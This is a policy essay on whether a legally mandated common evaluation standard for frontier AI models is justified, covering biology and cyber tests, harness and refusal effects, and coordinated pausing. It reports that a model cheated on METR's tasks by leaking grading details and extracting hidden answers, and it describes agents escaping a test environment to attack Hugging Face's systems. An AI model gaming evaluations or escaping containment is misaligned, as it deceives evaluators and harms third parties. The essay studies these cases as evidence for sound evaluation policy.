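# Whether coordination benefits justify a mandatory common evaluation standard for frontier AI models

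## How frontier models are evaluated, and what a mandated standard would change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models (labs) test whether the models could help someone do great harm, for example by making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. So far, each lab largely chooses its own tests and decides what to publish about them. A government could require every lab to use the same method. That method might be worse than one a lab already has, so the requirement makes sense only if the benefits of a shared method outweigh any loss in quality.

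An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the labs' industry body, describes three common ways of assessing dangerous abilities. A lab can compare a new model with an older one that it already judged safe. It can test for a single skill that an attack could not succeed without, which the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. It can also simulate a long stretch of an attack, for instance by giving novices a laboratory task, some with the model's help and some without. Trials with people take far longer than automated question sets, which give limited insight, but they reflect the real danger more closely.

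### One test, from question to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested whether the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI assumes that one of the main things a novice lacks is laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, so it relied mainly on four question sets that test for this skill.

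One of the four comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists between four and ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virology experts SecureBio tested scored 22.1% on average, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% to estimate the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and uses it as its warning threshold. Astra scored 55.78%.

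That score depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous requests, and a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it. The company therefore also publishes an upper bound of 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a success. SecureBio ran the test on a pre-release version of Astra, excluded the refused questions, and got 57.8%. (OpenAI's two scores imply that excluding refusals from its own run would give about 60%.) All these figures are far above 31%, so the choice did not matter on this test, although it did on another.

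| Question set | OpenAI's warning line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Troubleshooting of published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rarely write down, Astra's adjusted score is above the line and its unadjusted score is well below it. OpenAI used the adjusted score and reported that Astra was above the line on three tests out of four. With unadjusted scores, it would have been two. Refusals can dominate a result. SecureBio found that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other biology tests. At a 90% refusal rate, a score that leaves refusals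 out may rest on only a tenth of the questions.

OpenAI judged from these results, without using a formula, that it should treat Astra as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The company calls its warning lines indicative and the designation a precaution, and says that laboratory trials with people might still change it. It also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and it may drop them.

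OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written policy on severe risks, bars the company from releasing a model designated High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and the model went on sale. In biology, those safeguards consist mainly of refusals, automatic blocks and account bans.

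### Who runs the tests, and through what

Labs still do much of the testing themselves, each within its own framework, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio also test models. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside evaluators useful for confirming a lab's claims, bringing an independent method and supplying expertise the lab lacks. But they work on terms they negotiate with the lab. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for examining Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary code that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

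Government institutes are the other main group of testers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and AISI drew no conclusion about well-defended systems.

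AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still climbing at that limit. With a smaller budget, the same model on the same network would have looked less dangerous. The budget is part of the harness, which is what testers call the software, tools and settings they use to run a model during a test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software are part of what a test of an AI agent measures, so a failure may come from a broken harness rather than a weak model.

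Competent testers can also form different views of the same model, as happened with Astra's cyber tests. OpenAI reserves its top level, "Critical", for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems (systems with strong extra defences) without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that, after preliminary tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried the model had seen such flaws in its training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent ones. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new test. OpenAI's own experts next had the model attack a hardened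 browser. It had a working attack after 29 hours, though against a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

Irregular, a security firm that OpenAI brought in, gave Astra 226 of its own challenges. The model solved 86 of them, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still designated Astra as Critical. It delayed parts of the release and at first gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, a restriction Axios described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It is not clear from what OpenAI published whether it and Irregular mean the same thing by "hardened".

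### What a standard can fix

An evaluation standard is a written rule that specifies one or more of the six layers of this process: vocabulary, report format, test procedure, test content, danger threshold and required action.

A shared vocabulary is the least demanding thing a standard could require, because a lab can adopt the terms without changing how it tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes that current evaluations differ in their methods, purpose and terminology, and it proposes common terms. For example, a "maximal capability evaluation" examines a model before the lab adds safeguards, and a "safeguard evaluation" examines it afterwards.

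A standard for report format goes a little further and governs what the lab must disclose. McCaslin and colleagues proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories for reports on chemical and biological tests. Outsiders can also use such a checklist to assess reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three lab reports from spring 2025, all published before the checklist. A rule of this kind could require OpenAI to state how it counts refusals but leave the choice of method to OpenAI.

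Test procedure covers how the tester runs and marks a test, including the harness, the number of attempts, the time available and the treatment of refusals. Government bodies have begun to write guidance on procedure. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. AISI (2026) describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. If a standard covered only procedure, each lab would still choose its own test questions.

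If the standard fixes test content, every model faces the same questions or tasks. AISI already does this on a small scale by running the attack test "The Last Ones" on models from different labs. In a later round, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. SecureBio's virology test may be the closest thing to shared test content inside the labs. According to an Anthropic document quoted on TakeOverBench's benchmark-tracking page *Biological weapons development*, the major labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum.

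A danger threshold is the test result at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI has thresholds called High and Critical. Anthropic has CB-1, for capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel kinds. Each company set its own thresholds and can change them, even though the two schemes look similar.

The required action is what a developer must do once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 and applied a package of protections it calls ASL-3. A mandate that set required actions would take over part of the decision OpenAI's leadership made about Astra.

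A standard that fixes only vocabulary and report format leaves a lab the most freedom, since the lab can still test as it likes. Fixing procedure and content removes its choice of method, and fixing thresholds and actions removes its judgement of what a result means and what to do about it. But a law need not adopt these layers in order. It could forbid the release of any model above a danger level described in words, and let each lab decide how to test for that. A numerical threshold is harder to set on its own. A threshold of 80% on the tacit-knowledge test means little unless the rule also fixes the questions and how refusals are treated, because Astra scored either 63% or 90% depending on such choices.

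Two standards with the same content can still bind very differently. An exclusive standard is one that labs must use instead of any other. An additive standard is one that they must use but may supplement with tests of their own. Suppose a law had named ExploitBench as the official cyber test. Under an additive rule OpenAI would have reported its 100%, explained its doubts about it, and put the results on newer flaws and the browser experiment beside it. Under an exclusive rule the 100% would have been the whole of the official evidence, whatever the company went on to learn in private. (In this case the suspect score pointed towards danger. A suspect score that pointed towards safety would have done more harm.)

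Requiring developers to evaluate their models is also different from requiring them to use one prescribed method, and El Filali and Bedar show that regulators have mostly done only the first. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act itself names no protocol. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed a testing standard that would set an overarching framework and leave specific methods open. Recent plans follow the same pattern. An Australian proposal of November 2026 would make labs allow independent evaluation, though most details are unsettled, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In December, six American companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors,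 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Many arguments for mandatory testing support only the looser duty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. That is a case for a quality floor, a minimum of testing that every lab must reach by whatever method. If labs test too little, a floor makes them test more, even if no two of them use the same test. Advocates of a common method must also show that having labs use the same method is itself beneficial.

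### The argument for a mandate

That further gain is the coordination benefit, which comes from labs using the same standard rather than from the standard's quality. It is weighed against the quality gap, which is how much worse the mandated standard measures risk than the standards labs would otherwise use. The argument for imposing a common standard by law, even an inferior one, has five premises.

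1. When labs' evaluations match, there is a coordination benefit.
2. Labs will not secure it unaided, or not soon enough.
3. A legal mandate would secure it.
4. The benefit exceeds the quality gap and the other costs of uniformity taken together.
5. No looser rule would secure as much.

The conclusion depends on all five. If labs would adopt a common standard anyway, the law is unnecessary. If labs can obey the law and still produce results that can't be compared, for example because each counts refusals differently, the law imposes the drawbacks of uniformity without the benefit. And if a reporting checklist would work as well, there is no reason to dictate the tests.

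The answer may also differ between layers. Someone could accept every premise for report format but reject the fourth for test content, where poorly chosen questions directly worsen the measurement. The fourth premise is also harder to satisfy for an exclusive standard than for an additive one, which lets a lab keep its better test and mainly requires extra staff and time, though time can be short, as it was for SecureBio, which had four working days.

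## What labs, governments and the public gain when evaluations match

The argument's first premise is that a common standard has a coordination benefit. To isolate that benefit from any other effects a standard might have, suppose that five labs use five different tests, all equally good at detecting danger, and then all switch to one of those tests. Each lab knows exactly as much about its own model as it did before. If governments, customers or the labs are better off anyway, for example because they can now tell which of the five models is the most dangerous, that improvement is the coordination benefit.

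As a formula, let V(m₁, …, m₅) be the value of all the results taken together when lab 1 uses method m₁, lab 2 uses m₂ and so on, and let s be the common method. Then:

coordination benefit = V(s, s, s, s, s) − V(m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄, m₅), where each m is as accurate as s.

Holding accuracy constant matters because a real switch to a common test usually changes accuracy too. If the common test is better than the tests it replaces, some of the improvement comes from better testing, and a government could get that part without a common test by telling labs to test better. If the common test is worse, the difference in quality is a loss.

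### Three gains that need no common standard

Labs could have some of the gains that might be credited to a common standard without adopting one. For example, a law could set a minimum quality for evaluations by guaranteeing outside evaluators 20 working days with each new model, instead of the four that SecureBio had with Astra. The evaluators would probably find more, and each could keep using its own tests.

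Disclosure also has value when evaluations don't match. OpenAI published two scores for Astra on the tacit-knowledge test, and readers who compare them can see how uncertain the result is, even if no other lab uses that test or counts refusals the same way.

The third gain comes from stopping labs from competing by testing less. Suppose each lab can win customers by cutting two weeks of testing, whatever its rivals do. Every lab then cuts its testing, although all would prefer that everyone tested fully. An agreement to test fully would not last without enforcement, because each lab would still profit from breaking it. In a coordination problem, by contrast, each lab is content to use either of two tests as long as the others use the same one, so once they have settled on a test, none has a reason to switch.

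*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a race of this kind. If a law required labs to hire an accredited evaluator, the least demanding evaluators would attract the most customers. The paper suggests that an international consortium could assign evaluators to labs and set the evaluators' prices. Labs could then no longer choose a lenient evaluator, even if every evaluator used a different test.

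Arguments for wide participation often combine these gains. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for many labs to undergo outside audits: labs can learn from a broader range of experience, and no lab can get ahead by cutting corners. The first is closer to a coordination benefit, though labs can learn a good deal from one another's audits even when the auditors use different methods. The second concerns a race between labs, which a quality floor would address.

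### Comparing models

When two labs use the same test, readers can compare their results. If four out of five labs share a test, readers can compare six pairs of labs, and when the fifth joins they can compare all ten. The last lab to join adds more comparisons than any lab before it, which is one reason to make a standard compulsory rather than leave a few labs outside it.

Small choices about method can change a result greatly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra (METR, 2026). The model cheated on some tasks. In one, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its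 work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the longer tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

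If two evaluators tested equally capable models and differed only in how they scored cheating, one model could appear to have a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the other's. A common scoring rule would prevent that, but it would not improve the measurement itself. Every report might give a figure like 11.3 hours, and readers would have less reason to ask about the other two figures. The rule would also have to cover prompts and the exact wording of instructions, since METR thinks these affect how often a model cheats.

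The harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, reports results for Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

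| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. Changing only the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly affected it in the other.

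*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra had scored 62.7%. TNW had published the faulty comparison itself. The mistake increased Astra's apparent lead from 55 percentage points to 92. Astra was far ahead either way, but if the models had been closer, the mismatch could have put them in the wrong order.

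These two striking cases might be unusual. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture by combining about 102,000 published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and individual contributors in one database. The results come from 30 organisations and cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). The researchers first had to reconcile the names, because the same model might appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". They then looked for cases where different parties had tested the same model on the same benchmark, and flagged scores that differed by more than 5%.

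For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. In 181 cases, at least two organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than the threshold. That sample is small, and the threshold does not account for chance variation between runs. Among all pairings that more than one party had reported, only 7.2% differed by that much. The database covers benchmarks of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for weapons or hacking. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for benchmarks of AI agents.

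Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations by outside testers in less numerical terms, drawing partly on their own experience. Testers assume different threats, mark answers differently and follow different protocols, and they often do not write down what would count as passing. Brundage and colleagues think this makes comparisons between assessments difficult or even meaningless.

The evidence shows that evaluation results often fail to match, sometimes by a very large margin. The evidence on how much harm this does is much weaker, because nobody seems to have measured how often a mismatch leads a reader to make a worse decision.

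### When the same procedure treats models differently

A common procedure may not be enough to make results comparable. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every model, but in July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI argued that the harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

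OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise a conversation that grows too long. When the company turned both features on, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores. It also set its limit at 175,000 tokens rather than characters, although it says the two are nearly equivalent for these games. But ARC Prize's own later results for Astra point in the same direction and are harder to dismiss.

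A model trained to work from visible notes might gain little from these two features. The Standard harness would suit it better than it suited Sol, so the two models' scores would partly reflect how well the harness fit each model.

ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does when it can use the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. For a dangerous capability, the Provider Adapter result usually matters more, because a capable attacker would not limit themselves to a minimal interface.

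Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the international network's guidance for outside evaluators covers both how to keep settings and scoring comparable and how to improve elicitation through repeated attempts. These aims can conflict. Some models will underperform if a standard fixes every setting, but if each tester tunes the settings to the model, the results will depend partly on how hard the tester tried.

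A standard could instead fix the effort, for example by allowing the same number of staff days and the same token budget for every model, and let testers choose the settings. The results would then show what a competent tester can get each model to do with that effort. That seems closer to what a government needs to know, although results would still vary with the tester's skill. The most useful procedure for comparing danger may also differ considerably between labs, which makes it harder to write into law and to check.

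### Repeating fewer tests

A lab that faces several governments or large customers may have to run similar tests for each. If they all accepted the same test, the lab could run it once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect unnecessary duplication to grow with the number of evaluators, which is a particular problem because experts are scarce. They also worry about gaps, such as half of all evaluators studying deception while nobody studies some other serious risk. But they want independent teams to verify important results, since the science is young. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't estimate how much a common standard would save.

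The figures from Reuel and colleagues suggest that the saving from dropping second runs may be small. If only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of pairings, the public record has too few repeated tests rather than too many. (Labs and agencies may repeat tests that they never publish, and two tests of the same danger under different names would not show up as a repetition.)

More of the waste may come from setting up an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts that they negotiate separately with each lab. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms, including what the evaluator may examine and publish. Evaluators also face software faults, strict limits on how fast they can query a model, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results.

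METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such terms. OpenAI provided a special guide to setting up its harness. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account. METR says both sides understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

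An evaluator who works with five labs may have to negotiate contract terms, including the right to publish findings, five times. Standard terms would save that effort, and readers would know what every evaluator had been free to publish. A government could secure this coordination benefit by standardising the contracts, without standardising the tests.

Brundage and colleagues argue that customers could also save effort, because companies and public agencies could rely on a shared independent assessment rather than each investigating a model themselves. This would help most where they lack technical staff. The argument is plausible, although the paper doesn't estimate how much effort would be saved. One trustworthy assessment of each model would save much of that effort even if the assessors used different methods. Governments may have more to gain from a common procedure, because an agency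 responsible for public safety is unlikely to accept a foreign agency's result unless it also accepts the method used.

### Pooling results

Researchers can learn more from many results than from one, provided they know how testers obtained them. They can estimate how much scores vary with the settings, how quickly an ability is improving, and eventually whether a high test score predicts real harm. For example, when METR's own measurement of Sol failed, it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which researchers can draw only if they have measured earlier models in a comparable way.

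Most published evaluation results omit information that another researcher would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure for the few settings needed, and at least one was missing in 96.5% of them. The maximum length of the model's output was missing in 95.6%, and the setting that controls how random its answers are in 93.9%. For benchmarks of AI agents, no result came with a description of the evaluation plan or of the limits on the test.

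In the 180 pairings that both the developer and an outside party had reported, the outside parties gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none. The researchers also listed 28 items that a reader might need to know about a benchmark, and the median benchmark's documentation included 10.7% of them. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the database did not draw on, but a researcher combining thousands of results would still have to hunt for them.

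These are mostly failures of reporting, so a common report format would fix much of the problem while leaving labs free to choose their tests. But if every lab uses different questions, a researcher with full documentation can see how each lab reached its score and still not know how 60% on one test relates to 60% on another. To link the two scales, at least some models have to take both tests. An additive standard with one shared test would provide that link.

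Pooling evidence is also harder for the most dangerous subjects. In a paper summarised in AISI's article, Canada's AI safety institute favours as much openness as possible between evaluators, but it would withhold sensitive biological and cyber datasets and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing them could help attackers, and test questions could end up in training data. Researchers would therefore have to pool much of the evidence on weapons and hacking in private. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several labs can already do some of this by spotting patterns and passing on effective safeguards from one lab to another.

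### Holding back together

A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model may want to stop work until it has better safeguards, but if it stops alone, it falls behind its rivals. It might be willing to stop if labs with similar models stopped too, but they would first have to accept that the danger was real.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

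1. Developers or others evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once the developers reach certain safety thresholds.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of its scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all use one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires developers to evaluate their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

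A common standard helps most at the third step, when a lab is asked to stop valuable work because a rival's model failed a test. A lab that has never used the test, or thinks the threshold is far too cautious, has an easy excuse to continue.

A shared test could help labs coordinate even if it is no more accurate than separate tests. Suppose two labs have models with the same dangerous ability, each lab's test has an 80% chance of detecting it, and the labs stop only if both tests detect it. If the tests are different and their errors are unrelated, the labs stop in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8). If both labs use the same test and it succeeds or fails for both at once, they stop in 80%.

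The result depends heavily on the rule for stopping. If the labs trusted each other's alarms and both stopped whenever either test raised one, two different tests would lead them to stop in 96% of cases. This calculation leaves out the extra false alarms that two tests would raise. Still, it suggests that the labs most need to recognise each other's results. Using the same test is one way to achieve that, and perhaps the easiest for companies that do not trust each other.

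Gruetzemacher and colleagues support the general idea but think the response need not be a full pause, since labs could restrict a model in other ways. They want evaluators and developers to share discoveries of dangerous capabilities quickly, much as security researchers share newly found software flaws. They noted in 2023 that there had been little work on what the responses should be or who should coordinate them.

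By 2026 the leading labs were asking for something similar. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. TNW's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists three things this would require, none of which existed: a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed thresholds, and a body with the authority to call the pause.

The next month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,171 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option to pause later, not a pause at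 that point. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei's first step was to place independent evaluators inside the labs, with access much like an employee's. That would help outsiders verify what labs do, but it would not by itself give the labs a common test.

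An accident in July helped bring the labs together. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the incident as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI paused some of its training without a joint agreement. Labs can therefore recognise a danger together, and one of them can stop work, without a common evaluation standard. The main attraction of an agreed test is that it could reveal such dangers before an accident does.

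Even with such a test, labs might not be allowed to act on it together. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement between competitors to slow development could break American competition law, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Alaga and Schuett had identified the same obstacle three years earlier. A legal duty to pause, as in their fourth version, would probably carry less of this risk than a private agreement. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) adds other obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. An evaluation standard can provide the danger signal and the threshold, but most of this potential benefit also depends on verification, authority and political will, which have to come from elsewhere.

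### Who would act on a comparison

A comparison has little value if it wouldn't change what anyone does. According to AISI's article, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking who will use the result, for what decision, and which results would change the next step.

By that test, some of the differences described above mattered less than they first appear to. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far apart, but METR still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far beyond existing ones. A common rule on cheating would have settled which estimate to publish, but it probably would not have changed the conclusion. Likewise, how refusals were treated changed the result of only one of Astra's four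 biology tests, and OpenAI did not decide by formula anyway.

Outsiders may have more use for comparable results than the labs do. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI because they cannot characterise the risk well enough. The researchers reasonably predict that audits will provide standardised data insurers could use to set prices, and that buyers will favour labs that pass rigorous audits.

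Whether a regulator needs a common test depends on the decision it has to make. If the law bars labs from releasing any model above a certain level of danger, the regulator has to know whether each model is above that level. It does not need to rank the models, so it could in principle accept a different test from every lab, provided each test was sound. But it would then need enough experts to judge each test in the short time before a release, whereas it would have to judge a common test only once.

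Officials may well lack the time to work out how results from different tests compare. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work on AI evaluation or policy, and everyone on the policy side wanted clear conclusions because they have little opportunity to piece together the technical details. Twelve interviews are thin evidence, but they suggest that a common test most helps readers who cannot easily correct for differences between tests themselves.

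## How large the gain must be to justify a worse standard

Two small models show how large the coordination benefit must be to make up for the quality gap. Their numbers are all invented for illustration.

### Two labs that each prefer their own test

Suppose Lab 1 has built test A and Lab 2 has built test B. Each lab values using its own test at 2 and the other's at 0, perhaps because its staff know its own test and its software is set up to run it. (Only the difference of 2 matters, so values of 10 and 8 would give the same results.) If both labs use the same test, each gains a further m.

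| | Lab 2 uses A | Lab 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 uses A | Lab 1 gets 2 + m, Lab 2 gets m | Each gets 2 |
| Lab 1 uses B | Each gets 0 | Lab 1 gets m, Lab 2 gets 2 + m |

When each lab uses its own test, their combined payoff is 4. When both use test A, their combined payoff is 2 + 2m, which is more than 4 if m is above 1. But Lab 2 gets only m from using test A and could get 2 by going back to test B, so it will stay with the common test only if m is at least 2.

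If m is below 1, separate tests are better, and the labs would choose them anyway.

If m is above 2, neither lab wants to leave a common test once both have adopted it, so no one has to enforce it. The labs may still disagree about which test to adopt, since each gets 2 more if its own is chosen. Economists call this a "battle of the sexes" game. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) use a very similar game to explain how firms choose technical standards. There, a firm gets B if each firm uses its own technology, C if both use the other firm's, and C + D if both use its own. A common standard is stable if C is larger than B. In the two-lab game, C is m and both B and D are 2, so the condition is that m is above 2.

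The fight can be slow. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) treats it as a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give up. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral party can sometimes improve matters by breaking the deadlock, even if it doesn't know which standard is better. A government could therefore also be useful above 2, by settling the choice sooner.

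When m is between 1 and 2, a common test is worth having but does not last by itself. Suppose m is 1.5 and both labs use test A. Lab 1 gets 3.5 and Lab 2 gets 1.5, which raises the total from 4 to 5 but leaves Lab 2 0.5 worse off than with its own test. Lab 1 has gained 1.5, so it could pay Lab 2 anything between 0.5 and 1.5 and leave both better off. If Lab 1 doesn't pay, a contract or a law has to keep Lab 2 from leaving.

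The labs might even welcome enforcement before they know whose test will be chosen. If they agreed to toss a coin and both use the winner's test, each could expect 2.5, compared with 2 from separate tests, but the loser would then want to back out. Farrell and Simcoe describe the same difficulty among firms. Firms that don't yet know which standard will suit them have good reason to commit to an efficient way of choosing one, but standard-setting is usually voluntary, and firms rarely bind themselves to the result.

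The table includes only the labs' gains, but much of the benefit from comparable results would go to governments, insurers and the public. Suppose these outsiders together gain 2 when both labs use the same test. A common test then raises the total whenever m is above 0, but Lab 2 still stays with it only if m is at least 2. Enforcement would therefore help when m is between 0 and 2, a range twice as wide as before.

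Economists call this a network externality. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes direct effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful when more people have one, from indirect effects, such as a computer becoming more useful when more people buy similar hardware because there will be more software for it. A shared test could have both effects, since each new user makes more results comparable and makes it more worthwhile to train evaluators and build tools for the test.

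People who ignore how their joining a network benefits others tend to join too little. Shy's *A Short Survey of Network Economics* (2010) cites a study by Gowrisankaran and Stavins, who found that use of the Federal Reserve's electronic payment system appeared to be below the best level for society and concluded that the Fed should encourage it. Shy also describes work by Farrell and Saloner, who showed that users can arrive at several standards without help when that is the best outcome, and by Church and Gandal, who found that a market may keep two standards when one would be better. The two-lab game has the same asymmetry, since the labs sometimes fail to match when they should but never match when they shouldn't.

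Real labs may differ in ways the game leaves out. In Berg's *A Duopoly Model of Technological Externalities*, two firms' production costs rise as they move away from their preferred standards, and moving could easily cost one firm more than the other. Besen and Farrell (1994) point out in *Choosing How to Compete* that firms may also disagree about whether to be compatible at all. A lab that expects to look worse in a direct comparison might gain nothing from matching its rivals' standard.

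### Six labs

With more labs, some of them may already use the same test. A mandate then has to be judged by how much it adds. The larger model needs six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
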